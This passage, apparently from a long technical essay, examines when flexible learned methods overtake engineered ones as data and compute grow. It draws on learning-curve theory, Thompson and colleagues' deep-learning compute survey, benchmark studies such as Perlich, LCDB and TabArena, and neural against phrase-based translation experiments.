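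In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues studied this situation in linear regression, using the perfect fit with the smallest weights. They reproduced a pattern called double descent, which researchers had already seen in neural networks. As the number of weights grows, error on new cases first falls, then rises to a peak around where the number of weights equals the number of examples, and then falls again. The exact formula above covers one side of the peak, where the flexible model's excess error is about 10 with 1,000 weights and 1,100 examples.

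Double descent makes d_l a poor measure of how much data a flexible method needs. In the crossover formula, going from a thousand weights to a million would delay the crossing from about 9,900 examples to about 10 million. Beyond the double-descent peak, extra weights can instead lower the error and bring the crossing forward. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) analyses cases with many features, each too weak to select in an informed way. Engineers would gain little from hand-picking ten features there.

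Another weakness is that much of the theory concerns worst-case bounds, which may not have the same shape as the curve for any actual task. Suppose the error on each possible task falls as c·e^(−cn), where c differs from task to task. At any given n, the worst task is the one with c = 1/n, and its error is about 0.37/n. The worst-case bound therefore falls only as 1/n, even though the error on every individual task falls exponentially.

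Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, studied the curves for individual tasks instead. They asked how fast the best learning algorithm for a given family of classifiers can reduce its error, when the task stays the same as the data grows. They assumed that the family contains classifiers with error as close to zero as one likes, so there is no approximation error. Apart from trivial cases, they proved that there are only three possibilities:

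- The error falls exponentially. Every finite family is like this.
- The error falls as 1/n, a power law with a slope of 1. An example is the family of rules that answer yes whenever a number is above some cutoff.
- The error approaches zero, but no guarantee about its speed holds for every task. The family of all possible classifiers is like this.

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) removes the assumption that a near-perfect classifier exists. The excess error can then fall exponentially, almost exponentially, slightly faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly.

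A method flexible enough to learn anything will eventually beat any engineered method with a fixed bias. But for any such flexible method and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is a task on which the method's error repeatedly exceeds what that rate would give. Theory can therefore guarantee a crossing without limiting how much data it will take.

Neural networks improve more slowly than the regression example suggests. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that models with a fixed number of parameters typically have slopes of 1/2 or 1, whereas the measured slopes for large neural networks are below 1/2. The slope strongly affects where the curves cross. If a flexible method has an error of 1 at n = 1 and no error floor, and an engineered method's error stays at 0.1, the curves cross at 10 examples when the slope is 1. At slopes of 0.35 and 0.07, the ends of the range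 that Hestness and colleagues measured, they cross at about 720 examples and about 190 trillion examples, respectively.

Hutter shows how shallow slopes could arise, using a program that only memorises. It answers correctly if it has seen an item before, so its error is the chance that the next item is new. Suppose a few items are common and many are rare, with the frequency of the i-th most common item proportional to i^(−(α+1)). The error after n examples then falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 0.1, the slope is only about 0.09, because the program keeps meeting rare items for the first time.

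*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the same formula from a general model of experience and concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the task and less on the learner. If this were true of engineered and learned methods, their slopes on the same task would be similar, and any crossing would have to come from a difference in floors. But neither model allows for generalisation, where learning about one case helps with another, and people usually build knowledge into a method to improve its generalisation.

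### From examples to compute

All the crossover points in this derivation are numbers of examples. According to Hutter, a curve against data has the same shape as a curve against training compute when the model stays the same size and uses each example once. Compute is then a fixed multiple of n, but the multiple differs between methods because it is roughly proportional to the number of weights.

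In the regression example, suppose one pass through the data is enough and uses one unit of compute per weight per example. When the two models' errors cross at 9,900 examples, the flexible model has used 9.9 million units and the engineered model 99,000. With equal compute, the engineered model could process 100 times as many examples as the flexible model. The flexible model's estimation error is therefore 10,000 times the engineered model's at equal compute, compared with 100 times at equal data. The curves still cross, at about 10 million units, because extra examples cannot lower the engineered model's bias.

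The sparsity penalty reduces the compute needed much less than the data needed. The program still has to handle all 1,000 weights, and it usually goes through the examples many times. One pass through 590 examples takes 590,000 units of compute, so after about seventeen passes the penalised model has used as much compute as the unpenalised one needed to reach its crossing.

Without error floors, a learned method can overtake an engineered one as data grows but not as compute grows. Thompson and colleagues argue that deep learning models need more parameters as the data grows, so their training compute rises at least with the square of the number of examples. Suppose a learned method starts with twice the error of an engineered one, and their slopes against data are 0.3 and 0.2. The learned method catches up at 1,024 times the starting amount of data. Now suppose its compute grows with the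 square of the data, while the engineered method's compute grows in proportion to the data. The learned method's slope against compute is then only 0.15, and the engineered method's is still 0.2. At equal compute, the learned method starts with more error and falls further behind.

A shortage of data can also prevent a crossing. With only 5,000 examples, the flexible regression model has an excess error of about 0.25 and the engineered model about 0.10, and a faster computer would not reduce either error. With the sparsity penalty, the flexible model's error on the same examples would be less than 0.02. The learned method would then overtake the engineered one because of a better algorithm, not more data or compute.

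## Simulated and surveyed costs of deep learning

Thompson and colleagues simulated a task much like the regression example above, then searched published papers for how much compute deep learning has needed in practice. Several of the main numbers differ between the paper's two versions, from July 2020 and July 2022.

### Four models of one simulated task

In the simulation, an outcome depends on 10 variables out of 1,000 candidates, plus random noise. Four models estimate the weights from examples:

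- The *oracle* model uses exactly the 10 variables that matter.
- The *expert* model uses 9 of them and one that doesn't matter.
- The *flexible* model uses all 1,000 and fits them by least squares.
- The *regularized* model also uses all 1,000, but with the Lasso's sparsity penalty.

*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), a magazine article by the same four authors, gives a medical example of the choice. Suppose 100 details of an X-ray reveal whether a patient has cancer, but nobody knows in advance which 100. Specialists in radiology and oncology could pick the variables, or a flexible system could test as many as possible and find the important ones itself, though it would need much more data and compute.

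The results are averages over 1,000 runs of each case. Error is measured as the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between a model's predictions and those of the true weights. The flexible model needed 1,500 examples to do as well as the oracle did with 15, and the regularized model needed 175. The regularized model did worse than the expert model when data was scarce but overtook it as the data grew.

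Mourtada's exact formula from the previous section gives a similar figure for the flexible model. An oracle with 10 weights and 15 examples has an excess error of 10/(15 − 10 − 1), or 2.5 times the noise variance. The flexible model, with 1,000 weights, reaches that error at about 1,400 examples. This is a low standard of accuracy, because the oracle has barely more examples than weights. At higher standards the flexible model still needs roughly 100 times the oracle's data, because it has 100 times as many weights.

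The expert model plateaus because its missing variable gives it an approximation error. If the ten variables are independent and equally important, the expert model will always miss a tenth of the variation that the oracle can predict. The useless variable does much less harm because it adds only to the estimation error.

An expert who lists too many variables therefore does much better than one who misses a variable. If the expert had listed all ten relevant variables and 40 useless ones, the model would have 50 weights and no error floor, so its excess error would be about 50·s²/n. The flexible model's excess error would be 1,000·s²/n and the regularized model's roughly 92·s²/n, on the sharper estimate in the previous section, so neither would catch up with the expert's model.

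The crossing in the simulation comes from the one variable that was deliberately left out. The simulation also guarantees that the flexible model can succeed, because the true relationship is a weighted sum and the ten relevant variables are among the candidates. It shows how a crossing can happen, but not how often real experts miss something important.

As in the earlier regression example, regularization saves much more data than compute. The table again counts one unit of compute per weight per example, for a single pass through the data.

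| Model | Weights | Examples needed to match the oracle | Compute for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| Regularized | 1,000 | 175 | 175,000 |
| Flexible | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500,000 |

The regularized model needs about 12 times as much data as the oracle but about 1,200 times as much compute. After nine passes through its examples, it has used more compute than the flexible model uses in one pass.

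### Why compute might grow with the fourth power of performance

Thompson and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that deep learning is expensive by design. They define performance as 1/RMSE, so halving the error doubles the performance. The argument has three steps:

1. Statistical theory says that RMSE generally falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Improving performance k-fold therefore takes at least k² times the examples.
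2. Deep learning models work best with more parameters than examples, so the number of parameters has to grow along with the data. It too rises at least k²-fold.
3. The cost of training is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so it rises at least k² · k² = k⁴-fold.

Doubling performance then takes at least 16 times the compute, and a tenfold improvement takes at least 10,000 times. This means a slope of at most 1/4 in the crossing-curves formula.

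The paper calls the result a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and the words "at least" make it sound firmer than it is. The 1/√n limit doesn't hold for every task, since Bousquet and colleagues showed that error on some classification tasks can fall exponentially. The second step matters just as much. If developers could add data without enlarging the model, compute would grow only with the square of performance. The exponent also depends on the measure of error. Halving the mean squared error takes only four times the compute, because it reduces the RMSE by a factor of √2.

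### The survey of published models

For the 2020 version, the authors reviewed 1,058 papers, which the AI news site Synced describes as covering image classification, object detection, question answering, named-entity recognition and machine translation. Named-entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. For each task, the authors fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes:

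log(1/error) = α + β·log(compute)

Here β is the slope, and compute grows as performance raised to the power 1/β. The reported exponent is 1/β. A high exponent means that improving performance takes a large increase in compute.

Of the tasks studied, ImageNet, a standard test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, had the most data. In the paper's 2020 version, the exponent relating compute to error on ImageNet was about 9, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13.9. Halving the error would therefore take 2^9, or about 500, times the compute, with an interval of 128 to about 15,000 times. Compute explained 43% of the variance in performance among 51 models. For three of the other tasks, the exponent was around 50, so halving the error would take about a quadrillion times the compute.

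The 2022 revision covered more papers and more tasks. It also measured ImageNet compute over the whole of training, whereas the first version counted the operations in one pass through the network.

| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 1,058 | 1,527 |
| ImageNet models in the main regression | 51 | 80 |
| ImageNet exponent (95% interval) | about 9 (7 to 13.9) | about 12 (10.6 to 14.1) |
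| ImageNet variance explained | 43% | 71% |
| Question answering exponent | about 8 | 10.5 |
| Object detection exponent | about 50 | 16 |
| Named-entity recognition exponent | about 50 | 37 |
| Machine translation exponent | about 50 | no reliable estimate |

The ImageNet result held up reasonably well. The two intervals overlap, and the new one is narrower. With an exponent of 12, halving the error takes about 4,000 times the compute. Thompson and colleagues found nearly the same exponent, 11.9, when they looked only at the most efficient tenth of models.

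The very high exponents were much less stable. An exponent is 1 divided by a slope, so when the slope is close to zero, a small change in it changes the exponent a lot. Slopes of 0.02 and 0.03, for example, give exponents of 50 and 33. These estimates also came from few models, between 12 and 33 per task across the two versions. Most papers don't report how much compute they used, and only about a quarter of the 785 models collected for the revision came with enough information to estimate it.

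For translation, the scoring system may have raised the exponent. The benchmark uses BLEU, which measures how closely a program's output matches the wording of a reference translation. The paper notes that even a human translator may not get full marks, because there are many good ways to translate a sentence. If "error" means the distance from a perfect BLEU score, it has a high floor that the fitted line doesn't account for. The fit therefore represents progress towards that floor as a very shallow slope.

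The paper suggests that the gap between the theoretical exponent of 4 and the measured ones leaves room for better algorithms. That may be true, but the theoretical and measured exponents describe different situations. In the theory, developers improve performance by adding examples, whereas ImageNet's labelled training set has stayed at about 1.2 million images, although some developers trained their models on other data first. The theory also measures error by RMSE, while the survey measures it by the images that models misclassify.

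### One line through many methods

The survey's line runs through models with different designs from different years, so its slope combines the effects of compute and better methods, unlike the slope of a scaling curve for a single method.

The difference can be large. If every method had a slope of 0.05, compute grew tenfold each year, and new designs cut the error by a further 10% a year, a line through the results would have a slope of about 0.096. Someone who attributed this slope to compute alone would expect to halve the error with about 1,400 times the compute, but with no new designs it would take about a million times.

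A milder version of this appears in the ImageNet data. When Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication to the 2022 regression as a proxy for better algorithms, the exponent rose from 12 to 15.5. In the 2020 version, adding the year had not changed the estimated effect of compute.

Soon after the first version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* appeared, the pseudonymous writer Gwern criticised it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Gwern complained that the paper relied on scattered results from the literature and ignored controlled experiments in which other researchers had scaled up a fixed design and measured the error precisely. Another commenter later objected that several of the studies Gwern had listed were in the paper's tables, but withdrew the objection after Gwern replied that those tables belonged to the 2022 version. Gwern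 was right about the first version, whose reference list omits even the measurements Hestness and colleagues had published three years earlier.

In the revision, Thompson and colleagues compare the survey with thirteen other studies, including that one, and defend pooling many methods. They argue that a survey of the whole field can capture innovations that researchers experimenting on one design didn't think of. They also argue that such experiments can make scaling look too good. They imagine a model that becomes useless if it is trained with one fewer operation. Its measured slope would be enormous, but only because the smaller version is broken.

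They suspect a milder form of this in NASNet, a family of image classifiers with an exponent of only 5.3. Extending NASNet's curve to the compute of one of the largest vision models gives an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than the best real system's. Nobody had seen a NASNet do this, so they conclude that the family probably doesn't scale as well as its curve predicts. The lack of such a result is weak evidence, because researchers may have moved on to other designs before building a NASNet that large. Another family, EfficientNet, had models close to the best available at most levels of compute, and its exponent of 12.3 was almost the same as the whole field's 12.2.

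The warning about broken small models also applies to comparisons between learned and engineered methods. If developers tune a learned method only for large compute budgets, it will perform worse at small ones than it would with careful tuning at each size. A plot of the two methods would then exaggerate both the learned method's initial disadvantage and how much faster it improves with compute.

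Gwern's criticism matters more for the crossing-curves model than for the paper's purpose. The paper estimates how much compute the field's progress has required, and pooling many methods is a reasonable way to do that. The model needs the slope of the curve for an unchanged method, which only a controlled experiment can isolate.

### The missing engineered curve

The survey covers only deep learning, so it can't show a crossing. Even a perfect estimate of the learned slope wouldn't determine the crossover point, which also depends on the engineered method's curve. Suppose a learned image classifier starts with twice the error of an engineered one and has a slope of 1/12, matching the 2022 exponent, and neither has an error floor. If the engineered classifier gains nothing from compute, the curves cross at 2^12, or about 4,000, times the starting compute. If its slope is half as steep as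 the learned one's, they cross at 2^24, or about 17 million, times the starting compute, and if the slopes are equal, they never cross.

Deep networks did have engineered competitors on ImageNet. Thompson and colleagues recount that the winners of its 2010 competition combined hand-designed image features with a support vector machine, a standard learned classifier. The right label was missing from their system's top five guesses for 28.2% of images. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network, cut this to 16.4%. Other researchers kept developing a related hand-designed approach until 2014. These results show when deep learning overtook the older systems, but the paper doesn't estimate those systems' compute, so we can't tell at what level of compute this happened.

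More compute clearly helped the deep networks overtake the older engineered features. In 2009 the networks were still too slow for large-scale applications. Moving them to graphics processors made them 5 to 15 times faster at first, and more than 35 times faster by 2012. But the survey has no test of the older features with 35 times the compute, or of AlexNet's design without the speed-up.

The authors also cite a direct comparison by Cunha and colleagues (2021) of neural and non-neural methods for classifying texts. The non-neural methods did better when data was limited, and the neural ones did better when it was plentiful. Switching to non-neural methods made classification more than 23 times faster but reduced performance by 5%. This is evidence of a crossing as data grows, but the non-neural methods also learn from examples, so they are only a partial stand-in for an engineered system.

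### Rising costs and the return of experts

Sutton based his lesson on the falling cost of compute. Thompson and colleagues cite his essay and accept that compute has driven progress, but point out that the total cost has been rising, because the compute used by the largest deep learning systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, far faster than hardware improved.

In their magazine article, Thompson and colleagues compare AlexNet with NASNet-A, a 2018 model that made half as many errors but used more than 1,000 times the compute. They calculate that better hardware supplied only a sixfold increase. The rest came from using more processors or running them for longer, which costs more money.

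Thompson and colleagues therefore draw nearly the opposite practical conclusion from Sutton's. Thompson told Synced in 2020 that researchers might eventually have to put more expert knowledge into their models, as people did in the early days of computing. He added that this would make the models more efficient but usually means more work for their designers. In the magazine article, Thompson and colleagues expect that without a breakthrough in algorithms or hardware, "the pendulum will likely swing back toward relying more on experts".

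According to *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, the field's founders tried to build general-purpose methods in the 1960s and 1970s. In the 1980s, expert systems full of hand-coded knowledge easily surpassed those methods. General methods moved ahead again in the 2010s, with more data and faster processors. This history shows that the more general approach isn't always the newer one. But the 1980s reversal wasn't simply a defeat of learned methods by engineered ones, because the early general methods included problem-solving programs that did not learn from data.

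Sutton and Thompson's group could both be right about the shape of the curves, but they disagree about how much compute people can afford. If the crossover point lies beyond the available budget, expert knowledge remains the better choice, even though the learned method would overtake it with more compute. The survey can't show whether this is true of any particular task, because it doesn't measure how much error expert knowledge would remove or what the experts' time would cost. The group's argument that future costs will be prohibitive also depends on extending the fitted line well beyond the data.

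Cost can also rule out a learned method that has become more accurate than the alternatives. Thompson and colleagues describe a large European supermarket chain whose deep learning system was markedly better at predicting which products customers would buy. Executives dropped it because they judged that it would cost too much to train and run.

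## Learning curves measured on many datasets

Thompson and colleagues' survey covered only deep learning, so it could not show a crossing. Researchers can detect one in controlled experiments by training two methods on growing samples of the same dataset and checking whether the method that leads on small samples still leads on large ones.

Both methods learn from examples, as in Ng and Jordan's comparison, so the simpler one is only a proxy for an engineered system. The horizontal axis is the number of examples, not compute.

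### Logistic regression against decision trees

In *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003) compared logistic regression with a more flexible method, C4.5, on 36 real two-class datasets. C4.5 is a standard program for building decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests on its features. A tree can represent patterns that logistic regression's weighted sum of features cannot. The largest training sample for each dataset ranged from 320 to 1.2 million examples, with a median of 12,800. Perlich and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the learning curves.

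| Result | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Curves crossed, trees ahead at the end | 11 |
| Curves crossed, logistic regression ahead at the end | 4 |
| Trees ahead throughout | 9 |
| Logistic regression ahead throughout | 5 |
| No clear difference | 6 |
| Winner depended on the measure of performance | 1 |

The curves crossed on 15 of the 36 datasets, and in 11 of those the flexible method finished ahead, as the model predicts. In the other four, the flexible method started ahead and was overtaken, possibly because a tree grown from few examples has few branches, so at first it may be the simpler of the two methods.

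A comparison at a single sample size can therefore be very misleading. When Perlich and colleagues picked the size that most favoured trees on each dataset, trees had 22 wins, 13 ties and 1 loss on accuracy. When they picked the sizes that most favoured logistic regression, trees had 8 wins, 14 ties and 14 losses on the same datasets. An earlier study by Lim, Loh and Shih had found logistic regression more accurate on average, but its training sets averaged only about 900 examples.

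The crossover point also depends on the performance measure. On the Adult dataset, trees became more accurate at around 10,000 examples, but at 40,000 they were still worse at ranking cases by how likely they were to belong to a class.

### How separable the classes are

Perlich and colleagues could predict fairly well which method would win from how cleanly the features separated the classes. They measured this separation by the best ranking score any of their methods reached. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

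Three datasets were so easy that every method did almost perfectly. On the others with a best score of at least 0.85, trees were more accurate at the largest sample size in all but two cases. On datasets with a best score of 0.8 or less, the methods often performed about equally. Where there was a clear difference on at least one measure, logistic regression was more accurate in six cases, tied in two and less accurate in two.

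Noise explains much of this. When the classes overlap heavily, a tree searches so many possible patterns that it picks up some that are due to chance. Noise has a similar effect in the regression example in the theory section, where the number of examples at the crossing is proportional to the noise variance, so noisier data delays the crossing without preventing it.

The Patent dataset fits this explanation. Its best score was only 0.75, but it was by far the largest dataset in the study, and trees overtook logistic regression after more than 100,000 examples. With a smaller sample, logistic regression would have won on Patent.

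Patent also shows a weakness in the measure of separability. The best score depends on how much data the methods had, and the trees' ranking scores were still rising on almost every dataset. With more data, some datasets might move from the low group to the high one. Separability is therefore useful for predicting which method will win with a given amount of data, but less reliable for predicting which will eventually win as the data grows.

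### Other pairs of methods

Ng and Jordan's experiments comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression produced a similar proportion of crossings, 7 in 15 datasets by Viering and Loog's count. Logistic regression was the slower starter in these experiments but usually the faster one against decision trees, so a method is "simple" or "flexible" only relative to its rival. Ng and Jordan's plots cover at most a few hundred examples, so some of the eight pairs that did not cross might have done so with more data.

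*Don't Rule Out Simple Models Prematurely* (Strang, van der Putten and colleagues, 2018) compared linear and non-linear classifiers across many more datasets. According to Viering and Loog, it used 294 datasets and found evidence that non-linear methods do better on large ones. The number of features also seemed to matter. This comparison is weaker evidence of crossings than a learning curve, because large and small datasets may differ in ways other than size.

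In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill objected that researchers were still comparing algorithms on a million words or less when hundreds of billions were available online. They trained several learning methods on up to a billion words of text to choose between commonly confused words, such as "to", "too" and "two". The examples needed no hand labelling, because ordinary text nearly always contains the right word already.

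Banko and Brill suggested that collecting more text might help the field more than improving methods on small collections. In the model's terms, this means moving along the curves instead of shifting them. But a later paper, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even a billion words were not enough to give stable estimates of how often some words occur.

### Crossings that small datasets can hide

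Some researchers have found few or no crossings. Perlich and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Ron Kohavi that compared naive Bayes with C4.5 on nine datasets. On eight of them, one method led at every training-set size. Kohavi concluded that in most cases the curves clearly would not cross even with much more data.

Viering and Loog note the objection that such datasets may be too small to reach the crossover point. The Patent result makes this objection plausible, because the trees took the lead only after the first 10,000 examples. Small datasets are still common in research. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found that among the most used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half had fewer than 1,000 examples.

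Small datasets also make it hard to distinguish methods that perform similarly. Eve and colleagues show that repeatedly splitting a dataset into new training and test sets makes results more precise. In one of their experiments, 20 splits gave about the same precision as a test set 11 times larger. But repeated splitting only reduces noise in the measured part of the curve and cannot reveal a crossing beyond the available data.

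The objection is not enough to explain every missing crossing, though, because no finite experiment could refute it. A crossing can also be missed because it falls below the smallest sample tested. Perlich and colleagues started at about five examples per weight in the logistic regression, and noted that trees are more likely to lead throughout when the curve starts at larger samples.

### Neural networks that kept their order

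The strongest contrary evidence comes from large neural networks. Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, trained networks of many designs on four image datasets. On ImageNet, the training samples ranged from about two images per class to the full 1.28 million images. Each network got the same number of training steps whatever the sample size, so only the amount of data changed. They found no pair of designs whose learning curves crossed by more than the measurement uncertainty.

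From this they proposed that if one sufficiently large network beats another at one sample size, it will on average beat the other at every sample size. They considered a network sufficiently large if doubling its size would bring no noticeable improvement. They knew of no theoretical argument for the hypothesis.

The result limits the scope of the crossing-curves model more than it contradicts the model. Bornschein and colleagues left logistic regression out of their hypothesis because no amount of scaling lets it represent every pattern. They expected all the large networks to approach the same final error with enough data. In the theory section's terms, such networks have little or no approximation error, so their curves don't have different floors that would make them cross.

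The networks were also fairly similar to one another. Most of the ImageNet models were standard convolutional networks. One was included for its different design, which uses attention to look at parts of an image in turn, but it also took its features from a convolutional network. The experiment is good evidence that choosing between two such networks on a small sample is often safe, but it provides little evidence about how a network compares with a hand-built system.

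### A database of learning curves

The experiments described so far compare a few methods at a time. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves for 28 methods on 265 datasets, most of them tables. Every curve starts at 16 training examples, and the sample grows by about 9% at each step. They trained each method up to 25 times at each size, using different random splits of the data, which took about 600,000 hours of processor time.

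A learning curve is well-behaved if its error never rises with more data and each additional example helps less than the one before. The power law in the crossing-curves formula always has this shape. The large majority of curves had appeared well-behaved in the first version of the database. Yan and colleagues measured four times as many points along each curve and tested whether departures from this shape were larger than chance would explain. About 14% of curves were significantly ill-behaved, compared with 8% when they applied the same tests to the first version. Up to 5% could be false alarms at the significance level they chose.

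The problem was concentrated in certain methods:

- Single decision trees and boosted trees were ill-behaved on fewer than 2% of datasets, and logistic regression on about 5%.
- A small neural network was ill-behaved on 28%. Many of its error peaks came from a software detail: at some sample sizes, the last batch of training data contained only one or a few examples. Putting all the features on a standard scale reduced the figure to 17%.
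- Linear discriminant analysis, an older method that separates classes with straight boundaries, was ill-behaved on 38%. Its error often peaked where the number of examples roughly equalled the number of features, much like the double-descent peak in the theory section.
- One type of support vector machine was ill-behaved on 58%, mostly because its error rose with more data and never recovered.

Yan and colleagues used the methods' default settings, so careful tuning might remove some of these problems. But a method whose error peaks can fall behind another method and then pass it again, so the crossing-curves model may not have a single crossover point.

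They also calculated a matrix of crossing probabilities for every pair of methods, using 72 of the datasets. For methods A and B, it gives the chance that A leads at the smallest sample size, the chance that A leads there but trails at the largest, and the chance that B overtakes A given that A led at first. The matrix compares only the two ends of the curves, so it doesn't count a crossing if two methods swap places twice.

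Yan and colleagues tested how crossing curves affect successive halving, a common shortcut for choosing a method. It trains all the candidates on a small sample, drops the worst, gives the rest more data and repeats. With five methods whose curves rarely cross, it almost always found the best or second-best one. It missed both of the top two about 80% of the time when it started from 16 examples and chose among five methods whose curves often cross.

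Picking one of the five at random would miss the top two only 60% of the time, so early results in this group were a worse guide than random choice. The shortcut did better when it started from 59 examples, which suggests that many of the important crossings happened very early. Yan and colleagues chose this group for its frequent crossings, so the 80% figure is not typical. Crossings within the first few dozen examples are also very different from the historical takeovers Sutton describes, which took decades of growth in computing.

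### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

Older methods stayed competitive with deep learning on tables of data, such as customer records. The leading ones are boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before. A newer alternative is the *tabular foundation model*, a neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of other tables, often generated by a program. Given a new table, the network takes the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training.

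*TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 small to medium-sized datasets and found that foundation models designed for small data matched or beat boosted trees. This reverses the starting order assumed in the crossing-curves model. Much of the reversal comes from pretraining. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) estimates that several existing foundation models were trained on between 40 billion and more than 100 billion rows before being applied to a new table. A learning curve that counts only the new table's rows omits this pretraining, which reduces the number of new examples needed, as an engineer's assumptions do.

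The range of dataset sizes on which foundation models lead has grown quickly. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the TabPFN-3 model beat three leading kinds of boosted tree on 13 large datasets, with up to a million training rows and 200 features. It won even when the boosted trees were tuned for eight hours. The developers ran this test on their own benchmark.

In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, on all but one dataset when predicting whether borrowers would default, and on all but one when predicting how much lenders would lose if they did. The two datasets that CatBoost won were both large, with 307,511 and 58,862 rows. The paper warns that datasets of different sizes also differ in other ways, including their number of features.

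As of 2026, foundation models lead on most small and medium-sized tables, and the winner on larger ones depends on the dataset. The ranking doesn't change at any single number of rows. Since 2025, the foundation models' range has grown partly through new models, which shift the curve, as well as through larger tables.

Accounting for compute could change the rankings again. Perlich and colleagues found that logistic regression, the simpler method, often took far longer to run than C4.5, depending on the software. TabPFN-3 makes its predictions in a single pass, while its tuned rivals were given eight hours of preparation, but that comparison leaves out the compute used to train TabPFN-3.

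## Translation and speech systems compared as training data grew

Machine translation and speech recognition test the crossing-curve model more closely than the general-purpose classifiers of the previous section. In both fields, an older system with many hand-designed stages competed with a neural network that learned more of the task as a whole, and researchers trained both on the same data at more than one size. In one translation experiment, the two systems' performance curves crossed much as the model predicts as the amount of training text grew. A second experiment tuned the network for small amounts of text, and the curves no longer crossed within the range it measured.

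### Phrase-based translation and its neural rival

Phrase-based statistical translation learns from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with human translations. The program links each word to its counterpart in the other language, then stores short phrases that translate each other in a table with scores. To translate a new sentence, it looks up the sentence's phrases in the table and arranges their translations in order.

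The statistical method originally chose between candidate translations with a simple formula. For a French sentence f, it picks the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) · P(f | e)

A *language model* supplies the first factor, how likely the sentence is as English. A *translation model* supplies the second, how likely the English sentence is to correspond to the French one. The language model needs only English text, which is far more plentiful than parallel text.

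People decided how to divide the translation task and designed many of the details. A typical system from 2012 allowed phrases of up to seven words, used a language model based on five-word sequences, and had a separate component for changes in word order. The phrases, probabilities and weights all came from data, so the system was partly learned, though more engineered than a neural network.

A neural translation system is a single network that reads the source sentence and writes the translation piece by piece. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, give two reasons why it might make better use of data than a phrase-based system. It represents similar words in similar ways, so examples of one can help with another. It can also base each choice on the whole source sentence and everything it has written so far, whereas the phrase-based system's language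 model uses only a few words. In the theory section's terms, this short context gives the phrase-based system an approximation error.

### How BLEU scores a translation

Both translation experiments used BLEU, the measure of overlap with human translations that appeared in Thompson and colleagues' survey. Its formula is:

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also appear in a human translation, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. B lowers the score if the output is too short and is 1 otherwise.

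Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Speech and Language Processing Lecture 13* (2014) includes the machine translation "Although wind howl . but the skies remain very tender", along with four human versions. Five of its ten words, counting the full stop, appear in at least one human version, so p₁ is 0.5. None of its two-word sequences do, so p₂ is zero, and the sentence would score zero on its own. Researchers normally avoid this problem by pooling the counts over a whole test set.

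According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023), researchers noticed early on that BLEU may favour phrase-based systems because it rewards matching phrases. If it does, the neural system overtakes the phrase-based one in quality before its BLEU score is higher.

### A crossing at about 15 million words

Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based systems to translate English into Spanish. They started with 1/1024 of their parallel text, about 0.4 million English words, and doubled the amount until they reached all 385.7 million. They built a second phrase-based system whose language model was trained on about 2 billion words of additional Spanish text. The scores below come from their chart, which Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) reproduce in the slides for *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*.

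| Parallel text (million words) | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 1.5 | 11.9 | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| 6.0 | 18.2 | 22.2 | 26.9 |
| 12.1 | 22.4 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 24.1 | 25.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| 96.4 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 192.9 | 30.3 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| 385.7 | 31.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

(The paper's text gives the plain phrase-based system 28.4 at full size instead of 28.6.)

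With the least training data, the neural system was useless. It turned an English headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. Its translations became respectable at about 6 million words, and Koehn and Knowles estimate that it overtook the plain phrase-based system at about 15 million.

When the phrase-based system used a large language model trained on extra Spanish text, the crossing came later, at somewhere between 96 and 193 million words of parallel text, roughly ten times as much as without it. This comparison favored the phrase-based system, because the network had no access to the extra text. But it also reflects a strength of the older design, whose separate language model could easily learn from text that had no translation.

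The phrase-based system kept improving as the training data grew, gaining 1.7 points from the first doubling and 0.8 from the last. The neural system gained 5.6 points from the first doubling and the same 0.8 from the last. It overtook the phrase-based system because its score rose so quickly from a very low start. The system with the large language model leveled off, gaining only 0.3 points from the last doubling. It used a fixed amount of extra Spanish text, which helped less as the parallel text grew, adding 5.4 points at the smallest size and 1.8 at the largest.

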